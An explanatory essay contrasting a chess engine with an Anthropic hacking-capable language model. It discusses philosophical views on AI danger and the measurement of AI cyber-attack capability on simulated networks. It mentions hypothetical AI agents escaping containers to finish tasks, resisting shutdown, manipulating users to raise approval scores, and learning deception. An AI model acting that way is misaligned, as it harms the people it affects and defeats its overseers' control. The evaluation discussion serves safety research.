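# Capability and dangerousness: whether an AI system should be judged by what it is or by what it can do

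## The question and the two programs used to ask it

The dangerousness of an AI system is the degree to which it could contribute to serious harm. Researchers, companies and legislators broadly agree that some systems are more dangerous than others, but they disagree about which features to judge them by. One camp looks at what a system is, meaning whether it has a mind, how its makers built it and how it is disposed to behave. Another looks at what the system can do, regardless of what it is. A third looks at who holds the system and what it connects to. The disagreement matters in practice because any law or company policy has to define the systems it covers by some feature, and different features pick out different systems.

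The first of the two programs is Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on an ordinary phone. In November 2026 it had a rating of about 3650 on one list of chess programs, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the gap between them is approximate, but no human has a realistic chance of beating Stockfish. Its strength threatens nobody except the opponents of people who use it to cheat online.

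The other program is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model (a network trained to predict text) from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said in the same announcement that it would not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, this was largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling catastrophic risks, did not require the decision, and Anthropic judged those risks to be low overall. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company's security researchers were most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete working break-in.

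Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan to let defenders repair their systems before comparable models spread. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, recounts how the chair of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the model. He also notes that some people doubted the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

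The restriction loosened within months. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released two versions of the same successor model, Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users and Fable 5 for the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 differs in having safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. The same split was still in place in November 2026, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered the latest pair.

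### How a chess program picks a move

The method behind Stockfish goes back to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which was the first paper to propose the method's two parts, according to a Stanford University history of computer chess. The first part is an evaluation function, a formula that scores any position, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program. The second is the minimax rule, which uses those scores on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program.

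A very small case shows the whole procedure. Suppose the program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The program works through all four lines and scores the positions at the end of them: 3 and 5 after move A, 2 and 9 after move B. The opponent picks the reply, so each move is worth only the lower of its two scores:

- move A: min(3, 5) = 3
- move B: min(2, 9) = 2

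The program then takes the larger of these, max(3, 2) = 3, and plays A. The 9 is the best position on the tree, but it doesn't affect the choice because a competent opponent would never allow it.

The program need not calculate the 9. Once it has found the 2, move B cannot be worth more than 2, and move A already guarantees 3, so the last position cannot change the choice. Programmers call this shortcut alpha–beta pruning. It always leads to a move as good as the full search would find, and it saves more work the deeper the search goes. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. A program that happens to examine the best moves first can choose its move after scoring fewer than 2,000. Stockfish searches far deeper than that, adds many refinements, and scores positions with a small trained network instead of Shannon's hand-written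 formula, but it still searches for the best guaranteed score.

### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that use constants called weights, whose values come from training. For any text, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the cat sat on the", it might give 0.6 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this for each token in the answer.

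Training begins with pretraining, in which a program feeds the network existing text and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about computer networks by hand, but anything that helps lower the penalty can end up in the weights. Mythos Preview's pretraining text came from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and the output of other models.

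The model then goes through further training, in which people or other programs generally grade its outputs and the weights are adjusted to make highly graded outputs more likely. Anthropic said this stage was meant to make Mythos Preview an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's "constitution", a document on how its models should behave. Hacking was not an explicit goal of any stage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account by Anthropic's own testers, attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

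The model produces only text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, checks the model's output for text in an agreed format, such as a command to open a file. It carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again, so its next prediction reflects the result. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* also divides agents into a model and a "harness", and stresses that the harness, too, shapes what the agent does.

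The scaffolding in Anthropic's tests was simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code into a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. They started the agent with a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The agent would typically read the code, guess at a possible flaw, run the software to check, and repeat. It finished by either stating that it had found nothing or writing a report that included a demonstration of the flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the testers pointed each copy of the agent at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

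Both programs are dumb in structure, in the sense that each repeats a short procedure many times. A student can write a working chess search in a page or two of code, and the loop that runs a language model is not much longer. A large language model also has billions of weights, however, and nobody can tell what it will do simply by reading them. The programs differ much more in their possible outputs. A chess program returns one legal move, usually out of a few dozen. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can return any of 10⁵⁰ strings of just ten tokens, and the longer strings include letters, operating system commands and entire programs, including chess programs. Text does nothing by itself, but when scaffolding passes a command to a command line, the computer runs it.

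### Capability, propensity, affordance, hazard and risk

People use these five words loosely, but much of the argument about dangerous systems depends on distinguishing them. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview in a sealed container can illustrate all five.

A capability is what a system can do when someone, or the system itself, tries to get a task done with stated tools, time and attempts. For example, Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems when a user directs it to look for them. A claim about a capability should state these conditions. Carlini and colleagues ran the agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000, and could not tell beforehand which run would find the most serious flaw. The claim should also state the task precisely. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that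 examined Anthropic's claims, warned against conflating finding a flaw with developing an attack that uses it. A system might be good at finding flaws but poor at developing attacks.

A propensity is what a system tends to do in a kind of situation when it could do otherwise. The container test reveals little about propensity because the agent was looking for a flaw at the testers' request. A test of propensity would give the same agent an ordinary programming job, include a forbidden shortcut that requires a break-in, and count how often the agent takes it. Anthropic reported that, by essentially all its measures, Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had trained, but added that the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because of its skill.

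An affordance is a means of action that the surroundings give a system. In the container, the agent had a command line and the source code but no internet access. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the same model under other conditions and reported that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". The network access is an affordance. Because the model was explicitly directed, the result is evidence of capability but does not show what the model would do undirected. Anthropic uses these terms similarly in its risk report on the model, where it considers an AI model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" and then examines its capabilities and propensities separately.

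A hazard is a feature of a thing that could contribute to harm. The ability to write working attacks is a hazard even in a sealed container, where it hurts no one. Something can be a hazard and still be useful on balance. Carlini and colleagues compare the model with fuzzers, programs that find software faults by feeding other programs many altered inputs. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Fuzzers have since become a standard tool of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, after what may be a rough transition.

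Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its size, given who has the system and where it runs. Take some invented figures. If anyone at all can use the model, suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that somebody causes $100 million of damage with it; the expected loss is $1 million a year. If only vetted defenders can use it, suppose the chance falls to one in ten thousand; the expected loss is then $10,000. The model has not changed, and neither has the hazard, but the risk is a hundred times smaller. (Multiplying chance by size is only the simplest way to combine them. Someone who thinks ruinous losses deserve extra weight would want a different formula.)

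*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, where people deliberately use a system to do harm; misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not intend; and systemic risk, where harm grows out of the way AI fits into an economy or a society. If an outsider uses the agent to attack a hospital's network, that is misuse. If the agent breaks out of its container to finish an assigned task more quickly, that is misalignment. The agent's capability may be identical in both cases, but its propensity matters far more in the second. Grey and Segerie say that most real risks combine several causes.

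### What "internal nature" can mean, and five answers

The claim that a system's danger depends on its internal nature can mean at least three things. It may be about mind, meaning whether the system has consciousness, understanding or real intentions, or only behaves as if it does. It may be about construction, which includes the algorithm, whether people wrote the program or trained it, its size and its permitted outputs. Or it may be about propensity, which belongs to the system as a temper belongs to a person, although testers mostly learn about it by watching behaviour. Someone who dismisses Mythos Preview as "just a program" could mean any of these.

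Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Anthropic knows how it trained Mythos Preview, but it still had to run a long series of tests to learn how the model tends to behave. It also says it is deeply uncertain whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally.

With internal nature split this way, there are five answers to what makes a program dangerous, and a person can hold more than one.

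- Its mind. Only something that understands what it is doing and intends it can be dangerous in its own right, and a mindless program is at most a tool in someone's hands.
- Its construction. The danger depends on the kind of program it is, for instance whether it is a hand-written search or a very large trained network, and whether it can put out only chess moves or any text at all.
- Its propensities. A program is dangerous if it tends to do harmful things when it could do otherwise, and a powerful program with reliably good tendencies is not.
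- Its capabilities. A program is dangerous if it can do enough damage when someone, or the program itself, tries. Grey and Segerie quote the AI researcher Connor Leahy in this spirit: "whether you call it intelligent or not, it can obviously solve problems".
- Its circumstances. The danger lies in who has the program, which affordances it has and how well other people have protected what it could reach, so that one and the same program can be harmless in a sealed container and dangerous on an open network.

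## Whether a system needs a mind to be dangerous

The philosopher John Searle argued in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (*The New York Review of Books*, 9 October 2014) that a machine without a mind cannot be dangerous in its own right. He was reviewing two books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Searle answered that a computer has no motives and so cannot decide to do this.

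### Searle's argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. A computer is not conscious, and running a program cannot make it conscious.
2. Without consciousness, nothing has real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. Setting out to destroy humanity takes a real motive.
4. A computer therefore cannot set out to destroy humanity, and superintelligent machines rising up by themselves are "not a real danger".

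The claim about consciousness rests partly on Searle's much older thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program's instructions for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding.

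In the review he adds that computation is "observer relative". A person really adds 2 and 2, whereas a pocket calculator goes through electrical changes that amount to addition only because people interpret them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes these passages at length, calls this a semantic quibble. It says that if a machine can argue with us about whether it is intelligent, it hardly matters what we call the process inside it.

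Searle thinks an artificial brain might be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, perhaps in quite different materials, just as an artificial heart pumps blood. But a computer model of a heart pumps nothing, and he denies that machines that merely run programs are conscious, which rules out both Stockfish and Mythos Preview. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, a sympathetic summary, Levine points out that Searle does not directly answer people who think consciousness arises from complex enough information processing. Levine answers them that a mouse can feel fear and a laptop apparently can't, so consciousness is probably something other than advanced processing.

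Searle uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to show what a system without consciousness lacks. Kasparov knew that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of neither, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess.

He then concedes that for many purposes the right behaviour is enough. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care whether it is conscious. He makes an exception for malice. If people fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, the motives have to be real, and without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". He also grants that a conscious person could easily program robots to kill every human they recognise, but he rules out a machine that chooses to kill on its own account.

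The exception for malice is hard to defend as a claim about danger. If behaviour is enough for a computer to fly a plane, it is also enough for the computer to fly the plane into a building. The passengers die whether or not the computer is conscious, though its consciousness may determine whether the crash is a murder or an accident.

### Danger without malice

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied within weeks. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) argues that Searle has the matter backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. He challenges Searle's last step, from "no real malice" to "no real danger", but not his account of consciousness. He points out that self-driving cars can obviously hurt people and that Google put great effort into making its own safe.

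Hibbard also describes two faults that don't require ill will. A program might delude itself about what it observes, or it might change the source of approval for its actions. For example, a program that gets a higher score whenever its users approve of what it does could raise the score by serving them better, or by changing them so that they approve of anything, which would harm them.

In January 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, published a longer reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It disputes the same step and also argues that Searle misread Bostrom. Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and he writes in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his book's concerns. On MIRI's reading, Bostrom fears something like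 Deep Blue acting on the physical world instead of a chessboard. Such a machine would resemble an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

MIRI quotes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows how a system without a mind could be dangerous. Russell says that if a program's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the program will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a program divides ten units of water between a factory and a village. If its objective is factory output, and output rises with the factory's share of the water, the best solution gives the factory all ten units and the village none, because the objective leaves out the village's share.

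The example shows that harm does not require malice, but not that anyone will build a machine capable of causing such harm on a large scale. MIRI acknowledges that it also assumes that a much more general version of Deep Blue is possible, and that the gap between what programmers intended and what they wrote would not also make the machine ineffective. A defender of Searle can dispute both assumptions, but these disputes are about capability and propensity, and knowing whether the machine is conscious would not settle them.

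MIRI also questions Searle's account of the mind, though more briefly, arguing that the brain is a physical mechanism, so other physical systems should be able to do what we call modelling one's surroundings and acting on likely consequences. Searle could accept this and reply that a computer would only be behaving *as if* it modelled and chose. That reply is consistent with his philosophy of mind, but it no longer supports his reassurance that machines will not set out to destroy us. "Setting out to destroy us" can mean consciously intending to, which a mindless machine cannot do, or it can mean computing a plan that ends in our destruction and carrying it out. Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov shows that a machine can compute a winning plan and carry it out without a conscious intention.

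### Whether consciousness would change a prediction

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that whether an AI system threatens humanity depends on "competence, not consciousness". Russell imagines someone analysing a program's code and predicting that it will work out a way to wipe out humanity and then carry it out, much as a chess program works out how to beat whoever plays against it. If that person then learns that running the code also produces a kind of consciousness, Russell says the prediction should not change, because it was based on the code. In a 2023 interview with CNN, he again called questions about consciousness irrelevant to whether AI systems endanger humanity.

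Like Hibbard, Russell rejects the inference that a system without a mind isn't dangerous, and he could do so while accepting everything Searle says about consciousness and motives. His example adds consciousness to a program that is already dangerous, but the same reasoning applies when consciousness is absent. If analysis of the code predicts a catastrophe, learning that the program isn't conscious is no reason to doubt the prediction.

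In symbols, let *B* be some behaviour, *C* the complete code together with its inputs, and *K* the fact that the program is conscious. Russell's claim is that

P(*B* | *C*, *K*) = P(*B* | *C*).

It seems right that *K* adds nothing once *C* is known, provided the analyst can work out from the code what the program will do. That is realistic for a small chess search, but nobody can do it for a large language model, and Russell himself told CNN that we don't know whether such models reason or have goals of their own. A tester of a language model has only *E*, a limited sample of its behaviour, so P(*B* | *E*, *K*) could differ from P(*B* | *E*).

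Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 AI systems pass the same safety test and that 20 of them are conscious. Later, 5 of the conscious systems and 4 of the other 80 resist being switched off. The chance that a system resists is then 9% if we know only that it passed the test, 25% if we also know that it is conscious, and 5% if we know that it is not. In this example, knowing whether a system is conscious would make our prediction much better, even though every system passed the test.

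Nobody actually has such figures, or an agreed test for consciousness that could produce them. But a tester who worries that a system will resist being switched off can try switching it off. MIRI compares the case with bears: people can predict what a bear will do without first deciding whether it is conscious, and the answer would not obviously change the safety advice.

Consciousness might also matter because some abilities require it. MIRI says that we may not be able to rule out that a machine would need human-like consciousness to match human planning. If that were so, and if Searle were right that programs are never conscious, then no program could plan as well as a human. But that limit would have to show up in what programs can do, and Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in major operating systems and write working attacks. Either that ability does not require consciousness or the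 model is conscious, and the computers it could attack are equally exposed in both cases.

### Agency, intelligence and capability

Luciano Floridi agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing, but does not conclude that they matter less. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that ordinary artefacts outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". They can do this largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. For Floridi, the pressing problem is what our surroundings gradually enable such systems to do.

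Floridi (2023) later applied the idea to language models. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* argues that ChatGPT and similar systems separate agency from intelligence, because they process text with extraordinary success while lacking any understanding. By agency he means acting effectively. The abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Unlike Searle, who denied that computers have any agency, Floridi thinks they can have it without a mind, so he can take the consequences of what they do seriously.

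Part of Floridi's evidence that AI models lack intelligence is out of date. In 2023 he pointed to false statements, failures of elementary logic and trouble with simple mathematics, which were faults of the models of that time. His main thesis can hold without them. A model that made fewer mistakes would be a more successful agent, but whether it understood anything would still be an open question.

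Carrigan (2023) raises a different objection in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*. He finds Floridi's line about having "liberated agency from intelligence" catchy, but he denies that ChatGPT is a free-standing system that improves itself. People choose the training data, and people or other programs grade the outputs. Crediting the resulting agency to the machine alone can leave out those who made it possible. This fairly corrects the account of where the ability comes from, but the system still has the ability after training.

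Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, recommends speaking of "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk. People define intelligence in different ways, tie it to consciousness, or dismiss the risk because the word has no agreed meaning. The basic argument for concern is that developers are on track to build generally capable systems within decades and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower humans. She argues that researchers can test and dispute both claims more easily if they talk about what the systems can do. She would keep the word "intelligence" for other discussions, such as whether a system really understands the world.

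Some readers of her proposal replied that "capability" hides the role of cognition. A system may learn to deceive as it gains other abilities, but the word makes it sound as if someone must choose each ability separately, which invites the question of why anyone would choose deception. A program that gets good enough at chess, for example, may learn to use feints because they win games. More generally, very different goals can favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or misleading an opponent, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. One reader noted that the strength of a robot arm is also a capability, but it does not spread into other abilities as reasoning does.

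The critics are right about how dangerous abilities arise. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was a by-product of more general improvements, which would have surprised someone who thinks of capabilities as separate items. Krakovna's vocabulary still works for measuring danger, because a test can establish that a model writes working attacks even if people disagree about what intelligence is.

### Harm by programs without minds

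Software has caused expensive damage for decades, and nobody thinks the programs responsible had beliefs or desires. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and this one got in through flaws in common programs and by guessing passwords. Before installing itself, it checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway every seventh time the answer was "yes".

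One in seven was far too often, because a machine that answered "yes" to 70 arriving copies would take on 10 more. Each copy used computing time, so computers slowed down and stopped working. By the usual estimate, the worm infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet, and the US General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris had wanted to demonstrate weak security. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late.

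The people behind NotPetya did intend harm. In June 2017 attackers hid the program in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software used by many Ukrainian businesses. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a leaked US National Security Agency attack tool. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total at more than $10 billion. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The attackers' malice explains why NotPetya existed and why it started in Ukraine, but the size of the loss depended more on the program's ability to spread and on security flaws in the systems it reached. It even spread to companies in Russia.

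MIRI uses a third case against Searle, in which nobody meant any harm. In 2012, defective code at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. The programs were, as MIRI puts it, "merely efficient at what they did".

Russell's larger but much less certain example is social media. Companies use fairly simple algorithms to pick posts that users will click on. Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by gradually making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme views are more predictable. He blames this for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. The mechanism is plausible for programs that learn from their history with each user, but tracing a political movement to an algorithm is far harder than tracing a trading loss to faulty code.

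None of these cases refutes Searle's narrow claim, since no worm wanted to hurt anyone and people wrote and released all these programs. But the cases count against the broader reassurance that Levine takes from Searle, that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them. "Misuse" describes NotPetya well, but it fits Morris's miscalculation awkwardly and Knight Capital's faulty code hardly at all. The comparison with a tool in someone's hand also fails when the owner can't stop the tool, as Morris found. Still, people had written in advance every rule these programs followed, whereas an AI agent works out many of its steps itself, and people may contribute only a paragraph of instructions.

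### What remains of Searle's view

Searle's distinction matters for blame. A court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine, and punishing the worm would have made no sense. If a program has no intentions, guilt has to rest with the people who wrote it, released it or failed to check it. Ned O'Gorman, in The Hedgehog Review (2014), is unconvinced by Searle's reassurance and sees a greater danger in our habit of treating computers as though they had beliefs and desires. That habit could let people shift their own responsibility onto a machine.

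Whether a system has a mind also matters for its moral status, meaning whether its own interests should count. Russell says in an endnote that subjective experience would certainly make a difference to how we should treat machines, and MIRI agrees that we would have to include a conscious AI's well-being in our moral considerations. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether Mythos Preview has experiences is therefore serious because the model may have interests of its own, regardless of any bearing on safety. Consciousness would matter for safety if it changed behaviour in ways that testers could not discover more directly.

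Searle's view suggests regulating the people who build and use the tool. Levine similarly urges readers to concentrate on the evil results of human behaviour. Such regulation can be strict, and it can cover accidents as well as malice. After the Knight Capital loss, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls on its trading systems, without asking whether the software had intended anything. Regulation works less well against people a court cannot reach, such as intelligence officers in another country.

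It also doesn't settle which duties the developers of a given tool should have. Stockfish and Mythos Preview are both tools, but few people would ask Stockfish's developers to vet their users. A regulator who accepts everything Searle says about consciousness would regard both programs as mindless, and would need some other difference between them to justify treating their developers differently.

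## What a capability is and how it is measured

The most obvious difference between Stockfish and Mythos Preview is in what they can do, but saying that a system "can" do something leaves a number of conditions unstated. Stockfish can beat Magnus Carlsen when it has a few seconds to search before each move. The same program would play far worse if it had to move after scoring a dozen positions. Whether a claim about what a language model can do is true often depends on such conditions.

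### "Can" as "would, if it tried"

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from Harding and Sharadin the definition that a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis because it defines what a system can do by what it would do under a certain condition.

A system has "tried" a task, in the sense used here, if its steps are directed at that task. The effort need not be conscious. If it had to be, Searle's claim that programs have no motives would imply that they have no capabilities either. A model that refuses to write an attack has not tried, so its refusal is no evidence that it couldn't write one. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),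 did so with American models when comparing them with a new Chinese model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The success rate that counts as "reliable" depends on the task. A calculator that got three sums in ten right would be useless, but a burglar who could open three safes in ten would be a serious threat to banks. It is safer to report the success rate and let readers decide whether it counts as reliable.

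Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability more practically, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This is easier to measure, but taken literally it would mean that every test measures a different capability. On the conditional analysis, two tests can measure the same capability under different conditions, which explains why their results may differ.

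A test can greatly understate what an AI system can do if it limits the system's computing effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many tests allow a modest number of tokens and a single answer, which they compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave language models between ten and a thousand times the usual token allowance and let them submit repeated answers. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including hacking and research-level mathematics. Newer models tended to make better use of the large allowances, so a test with a small allowance can miss much of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to publish a curve of success against computing effort instead of a single score.

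AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. For one set of short hacking tasks, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that models from different years can be compared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that results under this limit understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the figure it wants.

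### Present tools and tools within reach

What a system can do also depends on its surroundings. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separate three sets of capabilities:

- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A model without internet access cannot browse the web.
- Reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do by getting further affordances from where it is. A model might be unable to add two six-digit numbers but able to find an online calculator.
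- Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. A trained model in cold storage still has these, although it does nothing until someone loads it.

Stockfish and an agent differ most in what they can gain access to. Stockfish can't get new tools by playing chess moves, but an agent with a command line and internet access could download Stockfish and play at its strength, even if the agent's language model plays chess badly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which uses the same notion of affordances, gives the more worrying example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage login details, which it could use to give itself more computing power or wider access.

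An inventory of the tools an agent starts with may therefore leave out much of what it can do. Even an isolated container limits the agent only while the isolation holds, and a model good at finding software flaws might find one in the container.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A single test result depends on many conditions, as AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines across four subnetworks. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any login details and has to find flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

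Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

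A newer version of Mythos Preview later solved the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10 (2 in an earlier report). By July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that its developer had announced anyone would be able to download, solved it in 1 of 10.

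With only 10 attempts, 3 successes are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The jump from 3 to 6 could also be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

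The network was also an easy target in some ways. It had no defenders and few defensive tools, the attacker started with some access to it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### What repeated attempts add

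A success rate of 30% sounds modest, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.3, this gives a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% in ten. A weaker model can reach the same probability with more attempts. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, it takes 34 to reach 97%. A criminal group could afford ten attempts even if each cost several times the $85 that a run cost with Opus 4.6.

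But the attempts may not be independent, and then the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a model always breaks into 30% of company networks and never into the other 70%, because those lack the one kind of flaw it can exploit. Its chance of breaking into a network picked at random is 30%, and making ten attempts on that network instead of one doesn't raise it. Failed attempts can also alert a defender, who blocks later ones, which could not happen in The Last Ones.

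Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one AI model used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money and made the second attempt easier than the first.

The value of *p* is also uncertain. If the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 99%, even if the attempts are fully independent.

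An attacker with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best on questions a model can answer directly and worst on tasks, including most hacking, in which an agent gradually changes its surroundings. Splitting works poorly on those tasks because all progress is lost when a new attempt begins.

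### What failure shows

Suppose a model fails in all ten attempts. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this, at the 95% level, is the *p* for which ten straight failures have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So a model that has failed every attempt might still succeed about one time in four. At that rate, five more independent attempts would give it a 78% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper limit on its success rate to 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, which is a lot of testing when one run takes a day. This is a problem for any rule that takes effect at a measured level of ability, because a developer can easily stop testing too early.

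More runs reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they cannot rule out that another prompt, better tools or a larger budget would have produced a success. It can also be hard to tell which ability a model lacked when it failed. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do the task under the conditions of that run.

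AISI ran into this asymmetry with Zero Energy, a much harder network that it built over five months. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did so in all 12 attempts. By the same 95% reasoning, Astra's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. The typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

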